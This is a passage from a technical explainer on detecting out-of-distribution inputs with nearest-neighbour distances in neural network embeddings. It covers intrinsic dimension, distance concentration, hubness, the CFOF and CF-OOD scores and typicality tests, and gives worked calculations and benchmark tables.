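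Ansuini and colleagues also ran a control that supports the low values. They applied TwoNN to the VGG-16 embeddings and to Gaussian data with the same covariances. The estimate for the Gaussian data was two orders of magnitude higher and kept rising as they added points, while the estimate for the real embeddings was stable. TwoNN can therefore return large values, and the real embeddings' neighbours are arranged very differently from those in a cloud that fills the space. The exact numbers remain doubtful, and Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

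It is easy to check this at the scale of a particular detector. Schulte and Rügamer give the formula for the related method, which uses all k neighbours of x:

m̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(r_k(x) / r_i(x)) ]^(−1)

where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours. One can also simply compare r_100(x) with r_50(x). In 15 dimensions the 100th neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the 50th, but in 512 dimensions only about 0.1% farther.

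### Inputs off the surface

An OOD input need not lie on the surface that the ID embeddings occupy. Suppose that it lies at a distance t from a flat part of the surface, and that s is the distance from the nearest point on the surface to that point's k-th neighbour. By Pythagoras's theorem,

r_k(x) = √(t² + s²)

If s is 0.3, an input at t = 0.4 has a k-NN distance of 0.5 and is easy to tell from an ID image at 0.3. An input at t = 0.1 has a distance of 0.316, only 5% more than the ID image, and ordinary variation between ID images could easily hide that difference. More training images would reduce s and make the difference easier to detect, but with 15 intrinsic dimensions, reducing s from 0.3 to 0.1 takes about 14 million (3¹⁵) times as many.

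A surface has no volume in 512 dimensions, so ID embeddings that lie exactly on one have no density in the full space. As the sample grows, with k growing more slowly, the 512-dimensional estimate rises without limit on the surface and goes to zero everywhere else. The estimate therefore does not converge to a density, but it separates on-surface from off-surface inputs more and more accurately. This is one way a k-NN score can succeed when the density estimate behind it fails. The theorems of Bahri and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume a density in all d dimensions.

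Real embeddings lie at best near a surface, not exactly on it, and small deviations add up over many directions. Suppose that embeddings scatter around a 15-dimensional surface with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the other 497 directions. That scatter alone puts two training points about 0.32 apart, so neighbours that are 0.3 apart along the surface are 0.44 apart in total. More data can reduce only the distance along the surface.

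### When the dimension differs between regions

Different classes may lie on separate surfaces, each with its own intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer cite earlier work that found the estimated intrinsic dimension varied between classes in several image datasets.

Differences in dimension between classes can upset the ranking even when the classes are equally spread out. Suppose two classes have 5,000 training images each, and both evenly fill a region of radius 0.5, one in 5 dimensions and the other in 20. For an image at the centre of its class, the 50th neighbour is 0.20 away in the 5-dimensional class and 0.40 away in the 20-dimensional one. An OOD image near the 5-dimensional class, with its 50th neighbour at 0.30, would rank as more familiar than an ID image at the centre of the 20-dimensional class. A larger sample widens the gap. With 100 times as many images and the same k, the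 two distances would be 0.08 and 0.32.

*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) criticizes k-NN distance, LOF and several related scores for not allowing for variation in intrinsic dimension within a dataset. It introduces a score that, according to *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025), combines a local estimate of the dimension with the k-NN distance.

Even with the right exponent in each region, densities from regions of different dimension would not be comparable. One might be per unit of length and another per unit of area, so the larger number does not mean a more familiar input. The local dimension is also hard to estimate. With 50 neighbours, the formula for m̂(x) has a standard error of about 14%. In 15 dimensions, with a k-NN distance of 0.4, an error of that size changes the factor r_k(x)^(−m) about sevenfold.

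### Training the classifier to use fewer features

One possible remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. Ghosal and colleagues do this during training with a method called Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN). Their DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, computes embeddings of 342 numbers. The logit for a class is normally a weighted sum of all 342. SNN multiplies each feature by its weight, keeps only the largest quarter of the products and adds those up. The selection depends on both the image and the class, so a feature such as "screen" can contribute to the logits for both laptops and televisions. Training still uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

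They compared this with two other ways of choosing the quarter, using CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and averaging over several OOD datasets:

| Features used in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47.21% | 85.27% |
| Random quarter | 42.21% | 84.97% |
| Least relevant quarter | 63.96% | 80.82% |
| Most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.25% | 90.76% |

SNN cut FPR95 by 16 points without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The smaller number of features explains only part of this improvement. Using a random quarter of the features lowered FPR95 by 5 points and made AUROC slightly worse, while using the least relevant quarter made both measures much worse. Which features the network learns to use therefore matters more than how many it uses.

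Ghosal and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the gain either. With k = 20 and 50,000 training images, cutting the 342 dimensions to a quarter lowers the error term (k/n)^(1/d) from 0.98 to 0.91. SNN also computes the k-NN distance at test time over all 342 features of the retrained network, so the vectors don't get shorter. The training may well lower the intrinsic dimension, but Ghosal and colleagues don't report measuring it.

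Keeping too few features also hurts detection. It worked best with a quarter of the features and got worse with 5% (about 17), presumably because the network then lost information that separates ID from OOD inputs.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the standard near-OOD test, SNN lowered the FPR95 of the k-NN distance from 58.34% to 50.10%. Even with this special training, k-NN only about matched the Energy score, a simple score based on logits, which reached 50.64% on the ordinarily trained network. Much of the gain in the CIFAR-100 average also came from one OOD dataset, the LSUN scenes, where FPR95 fell from 66.09% to 24.43%.

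### One channel at a time

Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, avoid high-dimensional density estimation. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of numbers showing where some feature appears in the image. They average each channel over the grid to get one number per channel, then fit a separate one-dimensional kernel estimate for each channel using 5,000 training images, which is plenty in one dimension.

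They then combine the densities from all channels and layers in a weighted sum. They set the weights by training a logistic regression to tell ordinary training images from adversarial ones, which are copies with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. The method therefore needs no real OOD images.

They also fitted densities to whole layers, and tried Gaussian distributions in place of kernel estimates. The FPR95 values for a network trained on CIFAR-100 were:

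| OOD dataset | Whole layer, kernel | Whole layer, Gaussian | Per channel, kernel | Per channel, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 24.09% | 15.53% | 17.46% | 12.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.08% | 24.33% | 7.64% | 13.90% |
| LSUN | 28.47% | 28.68% | 3.73% | 5.10% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 33.49% | 29.46% | 6.07% | 7.50% |

The more flexible kernel estimate was worse than the Gaussian on three of the four datasets for whole layers, but better on three of the four for single channels, where data are plentiful. These results are roughly consistent with the sample-size argument.

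On CIFAR-10, however, Erdil and colleagues found that kernel estimates for whole layers did slightly better than those for single channels, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The per-channel version also gives the logistic regression far more weights to adjust, which may account for some of its advantage on CIFAR-100.

Separate estimates also lose information about how channels combine. Suppose two channels are always both high or both low in the training images. An input with one high and one low is very unusual, but each value is common on its own, so both densities and their weighted sum are typical. Erdil and colleagues write that the logistic regression takes dependencies between channels into account. It can reduce the weight of redundant channels, but a weighted sum of single-channel densities cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

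### Selected principal components

Another option is to keep a few principal components and search for neighbours in that smaller space. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. The OOD inputs are questions that the collection doesn't cover, and the embeddings are 768-dimensional vectors from a pretrained language model rather than an image classifier.

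They apply PCA to the document embeddings and keep either the components with the most variance or those that best separate known ID questions from known OOD questions, as measured by a t-test on each component. The simplest detector gives a new question the majority label of the training questions within a fixed radius, and treats it as OOD if there are no training questions within that radius.

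The table compares this detector with k-NN distance (k = 3) on all 768 dimensions. The figures are accuracies, averaged over four ordinary datasets and over three tests with hostile or artificially generated questions:

| Detector | Average dimensions used | Ordinary questions | Attack questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, most variance | 7 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| Fixed radius, best separation | 13 | 93.0% | 85.6% |
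| k-NN distance | 768 | 96.1% | 74.0% |

On ordinary questions, k-NN distance did better with all 768 dimensions than the fixed-radius detector did with 7 or 13. This suggests that neighbour distances can remain useful in hundreds of dimensions, perhaps because the embeddings already have a low intrinsic dimension.

The reduced versions did better on the attacks, but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained them on labelled OOD questions, which the t-test and the majority vote both need. The k-NN score measures only distance to ID questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer dimensions. It is also of limited use to someone who can't predict what the OOD inputs will look like.

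### A hundred reference images

A tiny sample can be enough when there are very few dimensions. In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) detect OOD images with about 100 ID images and only two features. The features come from a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise added to an image. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input and record the model's predictions at every level. One feature is the sum of the squared predictions, and the other is the sum of the squared changes in the predictions from each level to the next. Both should be larger for unfamiliar images. They use the same model, trained only on photographs of faces, for every ID dataset.

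They justify the small sample with a covering argument. If the ID points lie in a square 20 units wide, a grid with 1-unit spacing covers it with 400 points. By the same reasoning, 512 dimensions would take 20⁵¹², or about 10⁶⁶⁶, points. With 100 points and k = 1, the bias factor is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.98 in 512.

The score is a soft minimum of the distances d_i from the input to the reference points:

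s(x) = −T · log Σ exp(−d_i / T)

As T approaches zero, this becomes the distance to the nearest reference point. As T grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by average distance to all the points. They use T = 0.5, but AUROC changed by less than 5% for T between 0.1 and 20.

The average AUROC over 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets was 93.7%. DiffPath, a related diffusion method that used a whole training set, averaged 93.1%. Performance rose quickly between 10 and 100 reference images and then levelled off. However, an algorithm chose the 100 images to cover the ID data well, which requires a larger pool to choose from. In tests on two of the ID datasets, choosing the images at random lowered AUROC by about 1 percentage point.

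Li and colleagues also tried scores that correct for local density. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the ID datasets, a score modelled on LOF averaged 87.3%, against 87.8% for unweighted distances and 89.3% for the soft minimum. Their explanation, that 100 points are too few to estimate local density reliably, is plausible, but the half-point gap between the LOF-style score and unweighted distances is weak evidence for it.

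The two features did barely better than chance at near-OOD detection, with an AUROC of 54.7% when CIFAR-10 was ID and CIFAR-100 was OOD. (The paper also gives 77.4% for this pair, but only the lower figure fits its reported average for CIFAR-10.) More reference images would probably not help much, since performance had already levelled off. The features describe only how a face model responds to noise, which is enough to distinguish house numbers from photographs of objects but gives little information about which object is in a photograph.

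## Does distance still tell near from far in many dimensions?

With too few training points, the density estimate is coarse. High dimension can also make all the stored embeddings nearly equally far from a test image, and more data does little to fix that. The distance to the 50th nearest embedding might then seem to carry no information.

### The nearest and the farthest point

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the best-known result on this effect, distance concentration. Draw n reference points independently from one distribution in d dimensions, and choose a test point independently of them. Let D be the distance from the test point to a reference point. Suppose that for some fixed p > 0,

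Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as d → ∞

Then, for any ε > 0, as d grows with n fixed, the probability that the farthest reference point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the test point as the nearest one tends to 1. The test point can come from a different distribution than the reference points, so the theorem also covers OOD inputs.

The simplest case is a pair of vectors x and y whose coordinates are all independent and identically distributed. Write Z_i = (x_i − y_i)², so that the squared distance is Z_1 + … + Z_d. If each Z_i has mean μ and variance σ², the means add up to dμ and the variances to dσ², which makes the standard deviation σ√d. Squared distances therefore grow like d, but their spread grows only like √d. Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(dμ) with a standard deviation of about σ/(2√μ), whatever the value of d. For standard normal coordinates, μ is 2 and σ² is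 8:

| Dimensions | Mean squared distance | Its standard deviation | Mean distance | Standard deviation of distance, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 52% |
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 23% |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 14.1 | 7% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 64 | 32.0 | 3% |

In 512 dimensions, the nearest of 50,000 such points is typically about 28 away from a test point and the farthest about 36.

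The contrast between near and far can shrink with dimension even when coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points whose coordinates were all correlated with one another and had increasing variances, and the contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent uniform coordinates. With the uniform data, the farthest point was about 10⁷ times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions. Points on a two-dimensional plane kept the contrast of two-dimensional data even when each point had 100 coordinates, because the relative variance of their distances doesn't go to zero.

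### What a detector compares

A search engine has to pick the nearest items from one list of distances, and concentration makes that choice fragile. A detector computes one distance, r_k(x), for each test input and compares these distances across inputs. The theorem doesn't establish whether that comparison works.

A calculation shows that it can work very well or very badly under equally strong concentration. Let the ID embeddings have independent standard normal coordinates. One kind of OOD input has its mean shifted by 1.5 in 16 of the coordinates, and another has it shifted by 0.5 in every coordinate. The ID cloud is round, so apart from sampling noise the k-NN distance ranks inputs by how far they are from its centre. The resulting AUROCs are approximately:

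| Dimensions | Large shift in 16 coordinates | Small shift in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | over 99% | 67% |
| 128 | 92% | 90% |
| 512 | 78% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 65% | over 99.9% |

The large shift adds 36 to the squared distance from the centre in any number of dimensions. Among ID inputs, this squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d), which rises from 6 to 64 down the table, making the shift gradually harder to detect. The small shift adds 0.25 per dimension, so its total grows faster than the standard deviation. Detection therefore depends on how many dimensions differ between ID and OOD inputs.

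Ghosal and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of features to limit the effect of irrelevant ones. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that relevant features can also hide a shift, because the few directions that separate the classes in a trained classifier have such high variance that they mask signs of a shift in the remaining directions. Its method, D-KNN, splits each embedding into these two parts and calibrates them separately. The paper reports the best results to date on CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks.

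### When contrast survives

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem. If the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance tends to 1, then the relative variance of D^p tends to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. So if the relative variance stays above zero, some contrast remains however many dimensions there are.

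They then asked which data have this property. In their simplest model, each feature is a multiple of one hidden factor y plus independent noise:

x_i = a_i y + δ_i

As dimensions are added, the relative variance of the squared length of x tends to

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + Σ E[δ_i²] / Σ a_i²)²

Suppose that y and the noise are both standard normal and that a_i is 1 for a share of the features and 0 for the others. The limit is 0.5 if every feature depends on y, 0.017 if a tenth do, and 0.0002 if a hundredth do. Features that carry only noise increase the denominator but not the numerator. To avoid concentration, the number of features that depend on the hidden factor must grow in proportion to the total.

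Adding hidden factors need not make distances concentrate. Durrant and Kabán simulated data with up to 1,000 independent factors and found no concentration, because every factor affected every feature, which made the features highly correlated. When they made the factors' coefficient vectors orthogonal, which removes most of that correlation, concentration appeared as they added factors.

Classes often provide such shared structure. Suppose each class varies around its mean, and the class means also vary, both with variance 1 per coordinate. In 512 dimensions, the squared distance between two images is about 1,024, give or take 64, if they share a class, and about 2,048, give or take 128, if they don't. Both distances grow in proportion to d, so the gap between them stays far larger than their spread. If the class means differ in only 16 of the 512 coordinates, the squared distance between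 images of different classes falls to about 1,056, and the classes are hard to tell apart by distance.

Beyer and colleagues point out that clusters help only when the test point falls in or very near one of them. Otherwise all the clusters are about equally far away, and which one is nearest means little. That is a problem for classification but could help a detector. In the example above, an ID image has neighbours of its own class at a distance of about 32 or less. An OOD image drawn in the same way, but around its own class mean, has nothing much closer than 45. Its distances are nearly equal, but they are all large, which is enough for the score to separate it from the ID image.

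### Simulated and trained vectors

Much of the evidence about embeddings comes from randomly generated vectors rather than real embeddings. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) studies systems that retrieve text passages by embedding similarity, but its experiments used 500 random vectors in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from distributions such as the normal, uniform and lognormal. As the number of dimensions increased, the nearest and farthest distances became more similar, and small perturbations changed the list of nearest neighbours more often. After standardisation, the average cosine similarity behaved almost identically for all the distributions beyond about 100 dimensions.

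Lopez Fune used synthetic data to isolate the effect of geometry from the effects of training. But its coordinates are independent, which forces distances to concentrate. The results are therefore weak evidence about a trained classifier, whose embeddings have correlated features and separate classes.

*When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) also uses simulated vectors, drawn from distributions chosen to resemble several kinds of embedding. It compares the lengths of two random vectors instead of distances to a test point. For dense vectors, the typical difference was below 4% of the length. For vectors in which 99.8% of the entries are zero, as in some text-retrieval systems, it was above 36% with the ordinary Euclidean length. The number of coordinates alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly lengths concentrate, even among simulated vectors.

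Real datasets vary just as much in how well distance separates near from far. Durrant and Kabán compared gene-expression measurements with collections of text, both with thousands of dimensions. In the most concentrated gene dataset, with 9,857 dimensions, 90% of the samples had at least half of the others within 1.24 times the distance to their nearest neighbour (1.54 times the squared distance). Distances between texts were much more spread out, including in a collection of conference papers with 13,649 dimensions. Durrant and Kabán suggest that this helps explain why text is easier to classify. But the gene datasets had only 25 to 72 samples, compared with 1,740 conference papers. Having fewer samples puts the nearest neighbour farther away, which by itself lowers the contrast between near and far.

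None of those vectors came from a trained network. For networks, the evidence is thinner and mixed:

- Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined the internal representations of five language models. Distances concentrated in some cases but, to their surprise, not in all.
- *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) used k-NN distances to find unfamiliar objects in driving scenes. Smaller feature vectors improved detection with one network, a ConvNeXt, but the default size was best for a vision transformer. The paper concludes that dimensionality harms k-NN detection, "although not catastrophically".

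The detection results also show that distances retain some information in many dimensions. In Shin and Kim's tests, k-NN distance had a far-OOD AUROC of about 90% on the 2,048-dimensional embeddings of a ResNet-50.

### Hubs and antihubs

High dimension also makes neighbour relationships lopsided. The number of other points that have a given point among their k nearest neighbours always averages exactly k over all points, but it can vary widely from point to point. Points with very high counts are called hubs, and points with a count of zero are called antihubs.

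Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain how hubs arise in normally distributed data. Two random vectors x and y in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem, measuring from the mean of the data,

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A point y that is slightly closer to the mean than most is therefore also slightly closer to every other point. Because distances are concentrated, this small difference is enough to put y on many nearest-neighbor lists.

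In 512 dimensions, ‖y‖² averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. Among 50,000 such points with k = 50, by a rough calculation, a point whose ‖y‖² is two standard deviations below average appears in several hundred other points' neighbor lists. A point with average ‖y‖² appears in fewer than ten, and a point two standard deviations above average appears in almost none. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points take their place.

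Salvy and colleagues trace the effect more generally to differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points in dense regions appear more often as neighbours. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no such differences and no hubs, even in many dimensions, but rescaling real embeddings to length 1 doesn't spread them evenly. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows that hubs persist under cosine distance, with the average direction replacing the mean. It also argues that when embeddings form clusters, the centre of each cluster matters more than that of the whole dataset.

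Hubs do appear in trained embeddings. Salvy and colleagues measured 17 combinations of network and dataset with k = 5. Some of the results for photographs were:

| Network | Dataset | Appearances of the top 1% of points, relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv2 | CIFAR-10 | 6.5 times | 14% |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 5.7 times | 20% |
| InceptionV3 | CIFAR-10 | 9.0 times | 22% |
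| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 12.6 times | 20% |
| VGG-16 | LSUN bedrooms | 16.6 times | 31% |

Without hubness, they expect the top 1% of points to appear slightly more than twice as often as average and fewer than 1% of points to be antihubs. DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the fewest of any image network they tested. ImageNet with DINOv2 had the smallest excess among the top 1% of all 17 combinations of dataset and network. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 reduced the excess from 8.8 to 6.0 times on average and the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%.

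These networks are general image encoders, not the CIFAR-10 classifier of the running example. A classifier trained on the ID classes might have more or fewer hubs. This is easy to check with *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019), a Python package that measures hubness and offers several ways to reduce it.

### Does hubness harm the k-NN distance?

The k-NN score uses only the distances from the test point to the reference points, while hubness concerns how often reference points appear in other points' nearest-neighbor lists. Nobody appears to have tested how much hubness affects OOD detection with r_k(x), so we have to infer the effect from how the score works.

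Hubness may do little harm to the score. When a hub is among a test image's nearest neighbours, the distance between them is still correct. The hub's class may be wrong for the image, which matters to a k-NN classifier, but the score uses only the distance. Antihubs stay in the reference set and affect the score of any test image near them. Removing some of them would probably change few scores, since Sun and colleagues could discard a random 99% of the ImageNet embeddings with almost no effect on FPR95. Unlike a random sample, though, antihubs tend to lie in sparse regions, where an unusual ID image may have few other neighbours, so removing them could cause false alarms there.

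The central position that causes hubness may do more harm than hubness itself. An OOD input near the middle of the data is fairly close to many reference points, so it can get a short k-NN distance whether or not the data contain hubs. Scores that use the neighbours' own neighbourhoods, such as LOF, are also more exposed to hubness, because they depend on distances between reference points. Salvy and colleagues found problems from hubness in methods for judging generated images, which accept an image if it is no farther from a real image than that real image's k-th neighbour is. One could test the k-NN score by removing the antihubs from a reference set, removing the same number of random points from a copy, and comparing the two AUROCs.

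Hubs are also not always a defect. Nielsen and colleagues treated a language model's most probable next words as the "neighbours" of a text. A few words were neighbours of more than 10,000 texts, but these hubs were mostly common words such as "the", which are often the right guess. One model, Pythia, was correct 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time otherwise.

Removing hubness can also make a distance-based OOD score useless. The most effective method that Salvy and colleagues tested multiplies the distance between points i and j by factors δ_i and δ_j, and adjusts the factors until every point has the same average distance to its neighbours. The top 1% of points then appeared in neighbour lists only 1.7 times as often as average, and almost no antihubs remained. But if a test input gets its own factor in this way, its average neighbour distance becomes the same as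 every other point's, so a score based on that distance has an AUROC of 50%.

Salvy and colleagues encountered this problem when the correction made unrealistic generated images look normal. They added a filter that rejects an image if the difference between its factor and its neighbours' factors is larger than it is for 95% of real images. The filter serves much the same purpose as LOF.

### Counting from the reference points

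Another response is to reverse the question and ask how readily the reference points would count the test input as a neighbour. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, introduced a score of this kind, the concentration-free outlier factor. Let N_k(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours, with each point counting as its own first neighbour. For a dataset of n points that includes x, and a chosen fraction ϱ,

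CFOF(x) = the smallest k/n for which N_k(x) ≥ nϱ

The score is the shortest length, as a fraction of the dataset's size, that every point's list of nearest neighbours must have for x to appear on a fraction ϱ of the lists. If x is farther from most points than nearly all the other points are, its score is close to 1.

Adding a test input x to the earlier reference points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives n = 6. With ϱ = 0.5, x has to be on three lists. It is always on its own list, so it must also be on the lists of two reference points.

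For x = 2.5, the points 2 and 3 each have x as their second neighbour, after themselves, so k = 2 is enough and the score is 2/6. For x = 5.5, the point 4 lists itself, then 3, then x. The point 3 lists itself, 2, 4 and 1 before x, so k has to be 5. The results, with r_2(x) for comparison, are:

| x | Lists needed to reach length | CFOF | r_2(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
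| 10 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

x comes last on every reference point's list at both 10 and 20, so it gets the same score in both cases. This is harmless as long as ID inputs score lower.

Angiulli proves that, as the number of dimensions grows, the usual distance-based and density-based scores concentrate but CFOF does not, except in the extreme case of data with no tails. Scores concentrate when their standard deviation becomes negligible compared with their mean. This makes them hard to interpret, but AUROC depends only on their order.

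Angiulli finds that, for a single cluster in very high dimensions, a point's CFOF score depends on its distance from the mean, relative to the typical distance. The k-NN distance also rises with distance from the mean, so the two scores should rank points in nearly the same order. If so, any advantage of CFOF in detection must come from data with several clusters.

There the scores do differ, because CFOF uses the order of distances and not their size. If one cluster is an enlarged copy of another, corresponding points in the two get the same score. CFOF should therefore correct the earlier error, in which the k-NN distance gave an OOD image near the compact truck class a lower score than a typical bird. The trucks would have many other trucks closer to them than the OOD image, while the typical bird would be among the near neighbors of other birds, so CFOF should give the OOD image the higher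 score.

### CF-OOD

In *CF-OOD*, Angiulli, Fassetti and Zupi (2026) apply this score to classifiers. They take a sample of the training images and rescale their embeddings to length 1. They then compute a new image's CFOF score relative to this sample.

An exact calculation needs the distance between every pair of reference points, or about 1.25 billion distances for 50,000 embeddings. CF-OOD reduces the work by using the sample and precomputed histograms of distances to estimate how early the new image would come on each list. Angiulli and colleagues report that a small fraction of the ID data is enough and that the choice of the neighbourhood parameter is not critical.

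They tested the method on several network designs and eight OOD datasets: house numbers, textures, four sets of scenes and objects, and two kinds of random noise. A poster by Angiulli and colleagues gives the share of pairings in which CF-OOD had the higher AUROC:

| Compared with | CF-OOD higher | CF-OOD lower |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance ("KNN+") | 80% | 15% |
| Energy | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 5% |
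| Mahalanobis distance | 97.5% | 2.5% |

All the percentages in the comparison are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 pairings, perhaps eight datasets with five networks each. CF-OOD would then have beaten k-NN distance in 32 of them, lost in 6 and tied in 2. Sun and colleagues used "KNN+" to mean k-NN distance on a contrastively trained network. The poster doesn't define "KNN+" and labels the same method "KNN" elsewhere in the table, so the comparison may not have used contrastive training.

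The poster reports only wins and losses, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 10. The pairings are not independent, because the same networks and datasets recur. A quarter of the datasets are pure noise, which is of little practical interest. Angiulli and colleagues leave a broader range of ID datasets to future work, so the results don't show how CF-OOD would do on tests such as the near-OOD ones on ImageNet where k-NN distance is weakest.

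The comparison also can't show why CF-OOD did better. It may have avoided some of the harm from distance concentration, or it may have adjusted for differences in spread between classes, as LOF tries to do. Running CF-OOD, LOF and plain k-NN distance on the same embeddings, with the same reference sample, would help separate these explanations.

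## Why can an unfamiliar input score as more familiar than the training data?

In one test described earlier, the k-NN score ranked most house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Errors in the density estimate mostly pull AUROC towards 50%, so a consistent reversal usually has another cause. The density may really be high where the unfamiliar input falls.

### The empty centre

Suppose ID embeddings follow a standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions, and the reference set holds 50,000 of them. The squared distance from a point x to a random embedding averages ‖x‖² + 512. A new ID embedding has a squared length of about 512, so its distances to the reference embeddings average about 32, and its 50th-nearest neighbour is about 29 away. An OOD input whose embedding is exactly at the centre has an average distance of about 22.6, and its 50th-nearest neighbour is only about 20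 away.

The k-NN distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so the centre ranks as more familiar than every ID input in any realistic test set. This ranking agrees with the true density, which is e^256 (about 10¹¹¹) times as high at the centre as at a typical ID embedding.

Yet even the closest of the 50,000 embeddings is typically almost 20 away from the centre. Density is probability per unit volume, and the region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^511, and it grows faster than the density falls until r reaches about 22.6. Nearly all embeddings have lengths within 2 of that value.

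A low intrinsic dimension does not remove the effect. In 15 dimensions, the centre's 50th nearest neighbour is about 1.9 away, while a typical point's is about 2.9 away.

A classifier's embeddings, however, form clusters. Let the class means vary with standard deviation b in each coordinate, and let the embeddings within a class vary with standard deviation w. Two images of the same class are then about w√(2d) apart, while the overall centre is about √(d(b² + w²)) from every image. The overall centre therefore scores as familiar only if b is smaller than w. Training that makes classes compact helps to prevent that, but an OOD input can still land on the mean of a single class. It is then about w√d from that class's images, closer than they are to one another.

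### Tests of typicality

One alternative is to flag an input whose density is unusual in either direction. Let H be the entropy of the ID distribution, which is the average of −log p(X) over ID inputs. The typical set is the set of points x for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. In the 512-dimensional example, −log p(x) averages about 726 over ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 16. At the centre it is about 470, which is 16 standard deviations too low, so a typicality test flags the centre at once.

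The same idea works with the k-NN distance, by flagging an input if log r_k(x) is far above or far below its usual value on ID data. However, if the detector may wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs and half of those are allotted to unusually short distances, only 2.5% remain for long ones, so the threshold for long distances has to be higher.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested typicality on Glow, a generative network that computes a density for a whole image. Their own method, DoSE, computes several statistics from the network, such as the log-density and the two terms that add up to it. It fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each statistic on the training images, then adds up the logarithms of these densities. A low total means that the image is unusual in at least one respect. Some of the AUROCs were:

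| ID data | OOD data | Density | Typicality test | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 6.4% | 87.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced in size | 79.4% | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% |

The network gave images of house numbers a higher density than almost all CIFAR-10 images, and testing for typicality corrected most of this error. The test helped very little with CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, and it slightly lowered AUROC where low density was already a good sign of an OOD input. DoSE did better than the plain typicality test, which can miss an input when two unusual terms add up to an ordinary log-density.

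These are densities of pixels, so the results may not carry over to a classifier's embeddings. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry tried typicality on 128-dimensional embeddings in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*. They fit a Gaussian to each class and measure how far an input lies from the class mean along each of the Gaussian's axes, relative to the variance along that axis. To get the score, they subtract each value's average on the training images and add up the squared differences over all axes, for the input and its nearest neighbours.

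With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and a contrastively trained network, the typicality score's AUROC ranged from 75.5% to 89.8% over five OOD datasets. It beat k-NN distance on all five, though by less than 2 points on two. With ordinary cross-entropy training, its AUROC was close to chance or below it, between 42% and 51%. It was also close to chance on most ID-OOD pairs when Caltech-256 or Tiny ImageNet was the ID dataset, even with contrastive training.

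The comparison is flawed as a test of single inputs because Keshtmand and colleagues take the neighbours from the other test images instead of the training set. When they mixed 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with 10,000 house numbers, 94% of a house number's nearest neighbours were also house numbers. The score therefore combines evidence from about ten OOD images. That evidence would be missing in deployment if a single odd image appeared among thousands of ordinary ones.

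*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) combines typicality with nearest neighbours more directly. It computes four neighbour statistics for each image, including whether the image lies within the usual neighbour distance of any reference image and how many reference images lie close to it. It then fits a density model to these statistics on ID images, so an unusually high or low value can count against an input. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that ID and OOD embeddings follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and well-separated means, so it doesn't cover an OOD input at the centre of the ID distribution.

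### Short embeddings
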